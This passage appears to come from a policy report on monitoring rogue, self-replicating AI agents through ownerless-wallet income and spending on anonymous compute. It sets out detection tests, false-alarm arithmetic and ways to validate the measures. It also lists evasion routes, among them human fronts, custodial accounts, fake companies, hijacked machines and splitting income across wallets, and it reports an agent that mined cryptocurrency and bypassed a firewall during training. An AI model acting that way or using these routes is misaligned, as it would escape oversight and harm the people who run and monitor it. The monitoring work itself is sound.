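The 20 copies in the previous section's invented rogue group earn $5,000 a month from six customers. If they forward $4,500 of this to their hub, the group's wallets receive $9,500 in total. The measure records only $5,000, because the other $4,500 moved within the group.

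This works only if the analyst tests related wallets together. Suppose the hub once sent money to an exchange, so it fails the second test while the copies pass. If the hub then returns $1,000 to the copies for expenses, the payment appears to come from outside the group, and the measure rises to $6,000 although the group has earned nothing more. When one wallet in a group has a link to a possible owner, the analyst should reconsider the whole group, but the link doesn't automatically clear the other wallets.

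Stolen money should count as income, because it can pay for computing as wages do. For trading, only the profit should count, so an agent that buys a token for $80 and sells it for $100 has earned $20. If an agent creates a token and sells some of the supply, the money from those sales is income, but the market value of the unsold tokens is not.

### Why balances and token prices are poor substitutes

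The balances of ownerless wallets are easier to look up than their income, but they can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to earnings. The treasury of ai16z, the largest agent project that Yu and colleagues studied, peaked at about $23 million and had fallen to about $139,000 by the end of November 2025. The fall could be due to lower prices, withdrawals or both, and the balance alone doesn't show which. A rogue agent's income could also grow while its wallet stayed almost empty, if it spent every dollar it earned on more computing.

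An agent might also move its savings into another currency. Wu cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in which 36 language models made monetary choices in 9,000 scenarios. The models favoured stablecoins for payments (53%) and Bitcoin for long-term savings (79%). The institute has an evident interest in this result, but the possibility that agents move their savings is a good reason to record income when it arrives rather than infer it later from a wallet's balance.

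Token prices are even less informative. Some agents have their own tokens, which people buy in the hope that the price will rise, so the price can change without the agent gaining or losing a customer. The total value of tokens for the trading agent Axelrod peaked at $22.7 million, about 10,000 times the most its treasury ever held, which was $2,244. The agent tokens that Yu and colleagues tracked fell an average of 93% from their peaks.

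### Three ways a self-funding agent could hold its money

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. The arrangements differ in how much money reaches the original developer, which affects what the measure can detect.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the measure catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns | All the income, if the wallets pass the tests |
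| Shared wallet | All copies pay into and draw from one wallet that the developer set up | All the income while the developer stays hidden, but none once the developer cashes out through an exchange |
| Dual wallets | Each copy has a private wallet and sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer | The income of copies that have no surplus to send, and of the rest only while the developer stays hidden |

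Independent wallets most clearly belong in the measure. The developer receives nothing and can't cut off the agents' funds, so there may be no trail leading to a person. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the money and so keeps some control over the agents. If the developer can be identified, excluding the shared wallet's income from the measure is mostly correct.

With a dual wallet, the developer receives a regular income, but each copy of the agent keeps enough money to continue without the developer's help. If the developer can no longer stop the copies, they are rogue, but the measure excludes them because their payments lead to an identifiable person. Qu and colleagues expect shared and dual wallets to appear earlier than independent ones because they benefit developers, so the measure may miss many of the first self-funding agents. A partial remedy is to report separately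 the income of wallets whose only link to a person is money sent to that person, since the records show who benefits from such a wallet but not that anyone supervises it.

### The false-alarm problem

Even accurate tests will mostly flag innocent wallets if rogue ones are rare. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 wallets that had made x402 payments on Base. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of them are rogue and that a test flags 80% of rogue wallets and 1% of innocent ones. The test finds 40 rogue wallets but also flags about 4,900 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

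A second test of the same quality would help a lot if it were independent of the first, meaning that it had the same 1% chance of flagging an innocent wallet whether or not the first test had flagged it. Both tests would flag 32 rogue wallets and about 49 innocent ones, and investigators could check all 81. But 18 rogue wallets, more than a third, would now escape.

The five tests are unlikely to be independent. Someone who cares about privacy will avoid registries, exchanges and traceable purchases. An abandoned bot will have no top-ups and no withdrawals because nobody is looking after it. If the second test also flags 30% of the innocent wallets that the first test flags, about 1,475 false flags remain instead of 49. For half the flags to be correct, that share would have to be below about 0.7%.

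| Wallets tested | Tests | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 491,587 paying wallets | One | 40 | 4,915 | 0.8% |
| 491,587 paying wallets | Two, independent | 32 | 49 | 39% |
| 491,587 paying wallets | Two, overlapping (30%) | 32 | 1,475 | 2% |
| 116,781 receiving wallets | One | 40 | 1,167 | 3% |
| 1,341 busier sellers | One | 40 | 13 | 76% |

Testing fewer innocent wallets is a more reliable way to reduce false alarms, as the last two rows show. The signpost concerns income, so the test can leave out wallets that only make payments, as well as the many receiving wallets that earn too little to support an agent. Bitquery counted 1,341 busier sellers, meaning those that took at least ten payments on Base in July 2026. If all 50 rogue wallets were among them, about three in four alarms from a single test would be correct. That assumption is generous, since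 it would make about one busy seller in 27 rogue.

An income floor could serve the same purpose. Qu and colleagues define a self-funding agent as one whose expected revenue at least covers its costs, including the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an estimate from the AI developer MiniMax that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or roughly $730 a month running continuously. Very few x402 sellers earn close to that much. Ling and colleagues found that of the 624 addresses in Coinbase's catalogue that had ever taken a payment, only 97 had earned $100 or more in total. The floor should apply to groups of wallets rather than single ones, because a rogue agent could divide its sales among many addresses. It should also be well below $730 a month, because an agent can run on cheaper hardware or for only part of the day.

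Because the measure is in dollars, the income of each wrongly flagged wallet matters as well as the number of wrong flags. In the worked case, rogue agents' income starts at $5,000 a month. Wrongly classifying the payment processor's fee wallet as ownerless would add $59,295 a month, almost 12 times the rogue income. That is about 6% of the $1 million of legitimate trade, three times the leakage that the example allowed for the narrower measure. If investigators check the highest-earning wallets by hand first, they can remove most of the leakage without looking at thousands of wallets that earn a few dollars each.

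Better evidence would come from sources that don't share the ledger's weaknesses, such as checks on whether a web host still responds, or a hosting company's customer records. A person who avoids exchanges for privacy may still have given a name to the company that rents them a server.

### Agents launched to support themselves

Some people release self-funding agents on purpose, perhaps for profit or as an open-ended experiment. Qu and colleagues compare the second motive to the release of Bitcoin. If the creator can no longer stop such an agent, it is rogue and the measure should include it, even if it is harmless and didn't escape from anyone. It is a false positive only if the creator still controls it but hasn't said so publicly.

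The documented earnings of such agents are small or don't come from work:

- **A blogging agent.** It wrote and published more than 2,000 posts and earned about $200 in one week, or roughly 10 cents a post. At $1 an hour, a week's running costs would be $168, so it might have broken even. The figures come from its builder's own LinkedIn post and cover only that week. The blogging platform presumably paid the builder, in which case the income wouldn't appear in any ownerless wallet.
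- **Truth Terminal.** This chatbot manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It became known for a joke token called GOAT and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen. Yu and colleagues put its assets at $17,485 at the end of November 2025, and they found that its treasury had lost money overall. It has a known sponsor and would fail the tests.
- **Spore.fun.** Here, agents reproduce and compete with one another in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues describe the project without giving any earnings.

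Most projects of this type depend on issuing a joke token, which Qu and colleagues consider fragile because a platform can change its rules at any time. In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sovereign agents existed yet. An analyst who began measuring now would therefore expect to find almost no income apart from false alarms, and a few months of readings would show how much legitimate income the tests wrongly count.

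Abandoned bots are another kind of false positive. A forgotten script may keep collecting a few cents a day in a wallet that nobody looks after. But a script can't decide to rent another server, so its income should stay flat or decline. People who value privacy are harder to distinguish from rogue agents because their income can grow. Their wallets may show some human spending, though perhaps only after a long time.

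### Rogue income the tests would exclude

The measure can miss a rogue agent if a person acts as its front. A human helper, knowingly or not, could open an exchange account and pass on the money. The agent's wallet would then be linked to a customer whose identity had been checked. Investigators who questioned that customer might discover the truth, but in the measure the wallet would still count as owned. An agent that had taken over an identified person's wallet would be just as hard to detect.

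An agent's income is harder to see when the agent uses a custodial account. A custodial platform holds its customers' money in its own wallets and keeps a private record of how much belongs to each customer. When an agent with such an account makes a sale, the ledger shows a payment to the platform. The analyst excludes that payment because the platform is a known company. The agent's share appears only in the platform's records, and only the platform can check whether the customer behind the account is real.

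A third gap is that the first test excludes agents that have escaped from an organisation until the organisation closes down or admits the loss.

Each of these gaps lowers coverage. If the measure lost half its coverage, rogue income would have to double relative to legitimate trade to make up for it. In the worked case this would take about eight months, because rogue income grows by 25% a month and legitimate trade by 15%. It would be worse if rogue agents gradually moved to human helpers or custodial accounts, because ownerless income could then stay level or fall while rogue income kept growing.

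## Measure spending on compute bought without identification

The second narrow measure is spending on *anonymous compute*, which is computing capacity that a seller rents out without verifying the customer's identity. A rogue group grows only when it turns money into computing capacity. Income that it keeps in a wallet, loses on bad trades or spends on data doesn't add any agents. Spending on compute tracks the group's size more closely than income does, because every copy on a rented machine adds to the monthly bill. This measure also captures rogue agents that start with someone else's money and rent machines before they have earned anything.

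### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels between an ordinary software agent and one that no single company or government could easily shut down. An agent's compute spending should look different at each level. The last column below, which describes that spending, is an inference and not part of their scheme.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it | Who pays for compute |
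|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and computers | Ending the program or revoking its passwords | The sponsor |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | Shutting down its host, however much money it has | The agent, in roughly constant amounts |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones start | The copies, in growing amounts |
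| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite its own tools and strategies, and test the changes | The same, but the agent adapts to each countermeasure | The copies, perhaps switching sellers when rules change |

Level 2 begins at break-even:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference (running the model) and cloud services (servers and storage) are clearly compute, but most of an agent's other expenses are not.

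Level 3 adds a condition for persistence:

copies started per month > copies removed per month

It is uncertain whether any agent can yet reach level 2 without help. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from freelance projects, on which a leading agent had a success rate of 2.5%. Agents have improved since then, but success rates alone can't settle the question, because an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues knew of no thorough benchmark that measured revenue and costs together. They also point out that an agent could support itself with one narrow line of profitable work, even if it paid only some of the time.

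### From surplus to new copies

Qu and colleagues state the two conditions separately, but they are connected because a self-funding population can start new copies only with the money left after paying for its existing ones. A rough calculation shows how fast it could grow.

The main expense is renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run AI models. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, from an index of completed rentals on 16 October 2026. At that price, renting a server with eight H100s costs about $16,000 for a month of 730 hours.

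Suppose each copy earns $19,200 a month and its only cost is $16,000 in rent for a whole server. It then has $3,200 left each month, a fifth of the rent. If a new copy needs one month's rent in advance, five copies can together fund one new copy a month. If hosting companies remove 10% of the copies every month, the population grows by about 10% a month and doubles in roughly seven months.

In general,

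monthly growth = (income − running cost) ÷ cost of starting a copy − share removed

where income and running cost are per copy. With rent at $16,000, the results are:

| Monthly income per copy | No removals | 10% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 0% | −10% | −30% |
| $17,600 | 10% | 0% | −20% |
| $19,200 | 20% | 10% | −10% |
| $24,000 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| $32,000 | 100% | 90% | 70% |

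If 10% of copies are removed each month, each copy has to earn more than break-even, $17,600, to keep the population level. Above that, growth is very sensitive to income. Raising income per copy by a quarter, from $19,200 to $24,000, makes the population grow four times as fast. The 25% monthly growth in the earlier worked case would require about $21,600 per copy.

Removals may also slow growth more than the table shows. If each removed copy's earnings for that month are also lost, monthly growth in the $19,200 case with 10% removed falls from 10% to 8%, and doubling takes nine months.

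The rental price matters as much as income. At $2 per GPU-hour, the server would cost $11,680 a month, and a copy earning $14,000 would have $2,320 left, enough for the same 10% growth. At $2.74, that copy would lose about $2,000 a month. Not every customer can rent at $2.74. The index gives more weight to large rentals, and EconoTimes reports a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week, though it warns against comparing the two directly because they come from different data. If a rogue agent had to pay the advertised price, its server would cost $20,600 a month, and even the copy earning $19,200 would lose money.

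One server can run many agents at once, so the assumption that every copy needs its own server is too strict. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that publishes compute prices, calculates that a fully used rented machine running an openly available model can produce a million output tokens, the word fragments that models write, for $0.12 to $0.35. At those rates, $16,000 a month pays for at least about 46 billion tokens. An agent writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would need only about 130 million a month, so the money could in principle support several hundred agents. The real number would be lower, since agents also read a lot of text and machines are rarely busy all the time. A "copy" in the table is therefore better read as one server's worth of agents. Compute spending can show how much capacity a population has, but only roughly how many agents share it.

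### The reinvestment ratio

Ordinary companies rent GPUs too, and many of them are growing. One difference lies in where the surplus goes. A business eventually pays its owners, whereas a rogue population that is trying to grow has nobody to pay and can spend the money on more machines. The *reinvestment ratio* expresses this as

compute spending ÷ outside income

where outside income again leaves out starting funds and transfers within the group. The ratio is a proposal, not an established measure. The examples below, with invented incomes, all begin with one $16,000 server.

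| Who is renting | Outside income | Compute spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue group that reinvests its surplus | $19,200 | $19,200 | 1.00 |
| Business that pays its surplus to the owner | $19,200 | $16,000 | 0.83 |
| Rogue group with a larger surplus | $32,000 | $32,000 | 1.00 |
| Business with a larger surplus | $32,000 | $16,000 | 0.50 |
| Startup living on investors' money | $5,000 | $16,000 | 3.20 |

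The ratio is poor at distinguishing rogue groups from legitimate businesses when the surplus is small. A rogue group that spent a sixth of its income on tools and fees would also have a ratio of 0.83, the same as the business. The ratio works much better when the surplus is large, and the rogue groups with large surpluses are the ones that could grow fastest.

A ratio well above 1 means that the money is coming from somewhere other than sales, usually an investor or a hobbyist's salary. A rogue group spending its starting funds would look the same, but the trend can help identify it. If the group begins to support itself, its ratio should fall towards 1 while its compute spending keeps rising. A successful startup might follow the same path for a year or two before its owners take any money out, so a ratio near 1 is a reason to look for the owner but doesn't prove that there isn't one.

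The ratio, like income, has to be measured across a whole group of related wallets. If the hub in the hypothetical group of 20 copies spends the $4,500 it receives each month on servers, the group's ratio is 0.9. If each wallet were measured separately, none would attract attention, because the copies buy no compute and the hub has no outside income.

### What an observer could see

Blockchain records are the easiest evidence to get. An analyst who knows which addresses belong to compute sellers can add up the payments that ownerless wallets send them. But a seller may give every customer a different address, or collect payments through a processor that serves many other merchants. The ledger also doesn't show what the customer bought, and a hosting company may sell simple web hosting as well as GPUs. Some customers pay in advance, so a large payment can cover months of use.

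Sellers know much more, because their records show which machines a customer rented and for how long. They could also notice a set of accounts that all behave alike. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how autonomous software acquires resources, and sellers are in the best position to do this. But Ånestrand's scenario suggests that getting them to share what they find would be difficult.

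Decentralised compute networks are a partial exception. They connect customers with many independent machine owners and handle payment on a blockchain, so outsiders can often see the network's total revenue. That total includes spending by all customers, and an owner could inflate it by renting its own machine, much as some x402 operators pay themselves. If customers pay in the network's own token, the revenue in dollars also varies with the token's price. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. This could help an investigator, who could question the company behind such a project.

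All of this evidence is in dollars, and the price of compute changes quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly rate for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A customer who renewed at the new price would have spent 38% more for the same number of chips. That is close to the 40% excess that was enough to suggest a rogue population in the worked case.

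An analyst should therefore divide spending by the current price and track GPU-hours instead of dollars. This became easier in late 2026, when S&P Global Energy launched daily US price assessments for four Nvidia GPU models, with separate prices for on-demand rentals and for cheaper ones that the seller can interrupt. The conversion is still approximate when the analyst doesn't know which kind the customer rented.

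GPU shortages can also hide a rogue group's income from this measure. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out in early 2026. A rogue group with plenty of money might have found nothing to rent, in which case its compute spending would have stayed flat while its savings grew. Its spending could then jump when supply increased. Measuring income as well as compute spending would reveal these savings as they accumulated.

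### Whether the market is small enough

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the size of the market for compute that can be bought with cryptocurrency. The part sold without identification would be even harder to estimate, because a seller that accepts stablecoins may also verify its customers, and no survey seems to show how many do. But one can still calculate how small the market would have to be for the measure to work.

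Rogue spending is detectable once it exceeds 40% of legitimate spending, using the detection rule from the worked case and the same 20% forecasting error. An H100 rented at $2.74 an hour costs about $2,000 a month.

| Legitimate anonymous compute, per month | Rogue spending needed to show | H100s this would rent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $400,000 | 200 |
| $10 million | $4 million | 2,000 |
| $50 million | $20 million | 10,000 |
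| $100 million | $40 million | 20,000 |

METR (2024) judged that rogue agents could obtain GPUs without legal standing, and considered more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent a dangerous scale. Spending on anonymous compute would reveal a population before it reached that size only if the anonymous market were smaller than about $50 million a month. In a steady market of $10 million a month, a population growing by 25% a month would become detectable about seven months before it reached 10,000 H100s.

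The little evidence available suggests that the market is small, at least for decentralised networks. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the mainstream AI community has yet to adopt decentralised infrastructure in earnest, and that its supporters still need to show where it is cheaper. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, published on one such network's website, advertises an H100 at $2.73 an hour, almost exactly the price in the transaction index, so ordinary customers have little reason to switch on price alone. But other companies also accept cryptocurrency, and their sales could be much larger.

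If the market were too large, the analyst could count only purchases by ownerless wallets. Suppose, using made-up shares, that this keeps 60% of rogue spending and 5% of legitimate spending. The smallest detectable amount of rogue spending would then fall by a factor of 12. In a $50 million market, it would drop from $20 million a month to about $1.7 million, enough for about 830 H100s. A rogue population growing by 25% a month would take another 11 months to go from 830 H100s to 10,000.

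The 5% may be optimistic, because people who value privacy are likely to use wallets with no name attached and also to rent from sellers that don't ask for a name. Purchases by ownerless wallets could therefore include much of the legitimate market. The reinvestment ratio could help sort the remaining purchases. A hobbyist who rents a GPU usually pays with money earned elsewhere, so the wallet needs regular top-ups and has little income of its own.

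All these estimates also assume a 20% forecasting error. Nobody has shown that spending on anonymous compute can be predicted that accurately, and a single startup training a model could distort spending in a small market for months. An analyst would need perhaps a year of data to measure the actual error.

### Identification rules for cloud customers

Governments could shrink the anonymous market by requiring sellers to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It is unclear whether the department finalized the proposal. Later US measures mostly concern China, so they would affect rogue agents only indirectly.

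Export controls have long restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but did not stop them from renting time on chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's earlier guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 began to close this gap by allowing some chip exports to China only if the recipient used rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

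A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China and other listed countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Renting that many would cost around $1.5 million a month.

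The rule wasn't written for rogue agents. It depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, and a rogue agent has no headquarters. A group large enough to rent 100 H100s would be a serious discovery, but it would also fall far below the rule's licensing threshold.

Even so, the rule may lead sellers to ask all customers more questions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that because the rule also covers rentals through intermediaries, suppliers may need to know their customers' customers. Both law firms advise companies that want to avoid penalties, so they have reason to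 read the rule cautiously. Small sellers with older chips may not change their practices.

Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). A legal route for reporting could help measure spending on compute bought without identification more than another identity check would, because sellers' records contain most of what the blockchain leaves out. But because reporting would be voluntary, sellers could choose not to report a customer they wanted to keep.

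### What stricter checks would do to the measure

New rules could make the measure better or worse. Suppose a rule led 90% of legitimate customers to identify themselves while rogue agents carried on as before. The legitimate part of the anonymous market would shrink to a tenth of its size, and an analyst could detect a rogue population a tenth as large. But if rogue purchases also fell by 90% because the agents moved to places the analyst couldn't see, the analyst would be no better able to detect them. Total anonymous spending would still fall sharply, which someone might mistake for a decline in the threat.

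Qu and colleagues expect some such movement. They argue that controls by cloud companies and governments can make independent agents rarer but can't eliminate them, because agents can spread across providers and countries. Making them rarer would still help. In the growth example, an identity check that raised the cost of starting a copy from $16,000 to $32,000 would halve the number of new copies each month, and with 10% of copies removed each month, the population would stop growing. Good rules could therefore reduce the threat while making what remains harder to measure. An analyst should record the date of every rule change and treat a drop soon afterwards as a break in the data.

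### Compute that leaves no anonymous payment

A rogue agent may not need to buy compute anonymously. It could take over machines without paying, or buy through a real or invented company that passes the seller's checks. Purchases through a company would appear among ordinary business spending. An investigator could discover that no real person was behind the name the seller had on file, but the payment itself would give no reason to check.

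Owned hardware is also hard to detect. An agent that bought its own GPUs would make one large payment to a hardware shop and then pay only for electricity and space, so its compute spending would fall as its position became more secure. It would need a person to install the machines, which would create a witness and slow growth, so ownership is an unlikely way to double every few months, though it could suit a small group trying to persist.

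An agent can also pay a company to run a model for it instead of renting GPUs. Qu and colleagues report that some of these companies accept cryptocurrency. An analyst should count those payments as compute spending, since they keep the agent running. They are less worrying than server rentals because the company can cut the agent off. The analyst should report the two kinds of spending separately, because a group that switched to renting its own servers would be much harder to stop, even though its total spending might not rise.

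## Test the measures, set alarm thresholds and cover what payments miss

Rogue agents can earn money through bank accounts and run on machines they don't pay for. Measures of ownerless income and of spending on anonymous compute would both miss such agents. An alarm rule therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from payments, and analysts need to test how much the payment measures miss.

### Fraud paid into bank accounts

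METR argued in 2024 that rogue agents could afford to multiply, partly by committing fraud such as business email compromise. In this fraud, a scammer poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. According to a copy of METR's post on the Longterm Wiki, rogue agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The latest official figures suggest somewhat less. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from this kind of fraud at $3 billion in 2025, and 5% of that is $150 million. But IC3 counts only what victims report. If a quarter of losses went unreported, 5% of the total would be $200 million. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) cites research that 85% of fraud victims never report the crime, though companies may report large losses more often than individuals do. Scammers also keep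 less than their victims lose, because banks recover some payments and money launderers take a share.

Even $150 million a year is $12.5 million a month, nearly eight times the monthly x402 trade left after Artemis's filtering. That income would rent about 6,250 H100s year-round at $2.74 an hour each. None of the income would appear in the x402 totals, because the victims pay through banks, and a helper's exchange account could also hide it from the wallet tests. Spending on anonymous compute might still reveal the agents, but only if they rented their machines that way.

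Fraud complaints could fill part of this gap. In 2025 the FBI reported separately on fraud involving AI for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* lists 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total that SecurityWeek reports. These figures can't measure rogue income because a victim rarely knows whether a person was directing the software. But complaints often include account numbers or wallet addresses, which investigators could compare with their list of ownerless wallets.

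### Computing power that nobody pays for

An agent that uses someone else's machines has no compute bill of its own. One example is ROME, an Alibaba agent that carries out software tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the project's technical report, confirms that during training ROME used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. ROME also connected an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address in a way that can bypass a firewall's checks on incoming traffic.

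The report doesn't establish that ROME earned anything. Its account of the incident gives no amount mined and mentions no wallet, so it is unclear whether any coins arrived or who could have spent them. ROME also wasn't rogue in the sense used here, because it ran on servers the team controlled.

The team found out through network security alerts, not payment records. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, the team compared their times with the training logs and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

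Stolen access to AI models is just as hard to detect from payments, because the charge appears on the owner's bill and the thief pays nothing. GajShield, a security company, reports that attackers stole an access key from METR and used about $600,000 of AI credits, though a vendor's post is weak evidence for the exact sum.

Traces on websites and incident reports also revealed the unauthorised agent activity of summer 2026. Public accounts mostly describe break-ins, and none appears to mention income, so a payment measure would probably have missed this activity.

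### What happened to cryptocurrency crime as the market grew

Researchers have spent years estimating criminal income inside a fast-growing legitimate market. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) estimated how much bitcoin activity was illegal up to April 2017. They started with users whose bitcoin the authorities had seized and users who had traded with known darknet markets (anonymous online markets popular for illegal goods). They then used two methods to find similar users. One grouped users by whom they traded with, and the other used traits such as attempts to hide transactions. The methods classed 29% and 23% of users as mainly involved in illegal activity. On average across the two methods, these users made 46% of bitcoin transactions but accounted for 23% of the dollar value.

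Recent estimates are far lower. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts the illicit share of cryptocurrency volume at 1.2% in 2025. Chainalysis puts it below 1%, according to *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026). These are shares of dollar value, so they should be compared with the 23% figure, not the 46%. They also cover several blockchains and mostly include addresses the firms have already linked to crime, whereas Foley and colleagues tried to include unidentified criminals and estimated about four times as many illegal users as they could observe directly. Even four times TRM's share would be only about 5%, so growth in legitimate trade probably explains much of the fall.

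Meanwhile, the amount of illicit activity rose:

| Source | Period | Illicit amount | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | early 2016 to April 2017 | 21 million to 27 million users | 50% to 26% of users |
| TRM Labs | 2024 to 2025 | $64.5 billion to $158 billion | 1.3% to 1.2% of value |
| Chainalysis | 2024 to 2025 | $57.2 billion to at least $154 billion | slightly up, still below 1% of value |

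Over the period in the first row, the number of legal bitcoin users grew from 21 million to 77 million, so the illegal share almost halved even though the number of illegal users rose by nearly 30%. In TRM's figures, illicit value rose by 145%, but its share fell because the total grew by roughly 165%. Chainalysis found a similar increase in illicit value, but in its figures the illicit share rose.

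The same could happen with rogue agents. Suppose ownerless income rises from $20,000 to $30,000 a month while legitimate trade doubles from $1 million to $2 million. The ownerless share falls from about 2% to 1.5%, even though the agents can rent 50% more machines. A monthly report should therefore lead with the amount, since that determines how much compute the agents can afford. The share is useful for judging how hard the income is to detect, and the growth rate for judging how soon it could become dangerous.

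The share also depends on the choice of total. TRM now leaves out much high-frequency trading and money that circulates between addresses, because these inflate the total without reflecting real economic activity. It also compares illicit income with the money leaving exchanges and similar services, which gives 2.7% for 2025 instead of 1.2%. The simpler share has changed too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* quoted TRM's figures as 1.5% for 2025 and 1.7% for 2024, both higher than TRM's current ones.

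### Growth that comes from better detection

Growth rates can also be misleading, because investigators keep discovering old crimes. Torpey, in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, reports that Chainalysis raised its estimate of illicit income in 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) had already raised the 2023 figure from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Compared with the revised 2023 figure, the first 2024 estimate shows an 11% fall, while the revised one shows a 24% rise.

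TRM Labs raised its total for 2023 from $34.8 billion to more than $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and TRM now puts it at $73.3 billion in its latest report. TRM warns that its estimates tend to rise as investigations progress. It attributes much of the jump in 2025 to new sanctions against large organisations and to better identification of addresses. Income to darknet markets rose by 20% that year, compared with over 400% for sanctions-related activity.

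Analysts measuring ownerless income should keep both the original and the revised reading for every month. They can compare original readings with each other, or apply the latest tests to all past months, but comparing original readings with revised ones can hide growth or show growth that didn't happen. When the tests change, analysts should run the old and new versions side by side for a few months.

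A more serious limit of the precedent is that crime estimates start from addresses already known to be criminal. Investigators get these addresses from seizures, sanctions, court cases and victims, but they have no comparable list for rogue agents. Even with known addresses, estimates can miss much of the revenue. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) found that a fuller set of payment addresses raised the estimated revenue of the ransomware group DeadBolt 39-fold. It also found that some other estimation methods greatly overstated criminal revenue.

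The researchers found some of the missing addresses by tracing back from a known payment address to the one that released victims' decryption keys, then forward to other payment addresses. An analyst who had confirmed one rogue wallet could try something similar, tracing back to the wallet that funded it, then forward to other wallets funded from the same source. Without a confirmed case, analysts need other ways to check what their tests can detect.

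### Planted wallets

One way to test the measure is to create cases with known answers. Testers set up groups of wallets that behave as rogue agents might, and analysts apply their usual tests without knowing which wallets are planted. The share of planted income that the measure counts is an estimate of its coverage. Because the measure uses only payment records, the testers can run the wallets with ordinary scripts they control and don't have to release a real rogue agent.

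Suppose testers plant 40 groups with equal incomes:

| Behaviour of the planted group | Groups | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wallets with no link to a person | 10 | 9 |
| A shared wallet whose developer stays hidden | 10 | 8 |
| Private wallets that send some money to a known developer | 10 | 5 |
| Income through a human helper's account | 10 | 2 |

Overall, the measure catches 24 of the 40, or 60%. With so few groups, the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 75%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the mix is realistic. If most real rogue agents used human helpers, coverage would be closer to 20%, and detection in the earlier worked case would come about 13 months later. Testers should report each type separately and not rely on the average.

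Testers can measure leakage in the same way, using the wallets of volunteers whose identities they know but the analysts don't. The volunteers should include some of the privacy-minded people the wallet tests tend to flag. Afterwards, the testers must give an independent auditor a full list of planted wallets, so that income from those wallets can be removed from the published series.

Planted cases can also help estimate how many real ones exist. *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (2024) applies this idea to counts of homeless people. Organisers place some people among those sleeping outside and later ask whether they were counted. If the counters found 60% of the planted people and 30 others, about 50 others were probably there. In simulations with 15 planted people and a true population of 150, the median estimate was 149, but the range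 of plausible values was about 109 wide. With 100 planted people and a true population of 1,500, the range was about 442 wide, much narrower relative to the population.

People planted in a count aren't always sure whether a counter included them, but testers who plant wallets would know exactly which ones the analysts flagged. However, the estimate works only if planted wallets are about as easy to find as real rogue ones, and no one yet knows what real ones look like.

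### Back-testing on resolved cases

The second way to test a measure is to run it on old data from cases whose answers are now known. Marrinan describes a peer-reviewed test of Chainalysis's data against three illegal services whose addresses had become known. The firm had identified 25% of the sampled addresses for BestMixer, 79% for Hansa Market and 95% for Wall Street Market. Its false positive rates were between 0.01% and 0.15%.

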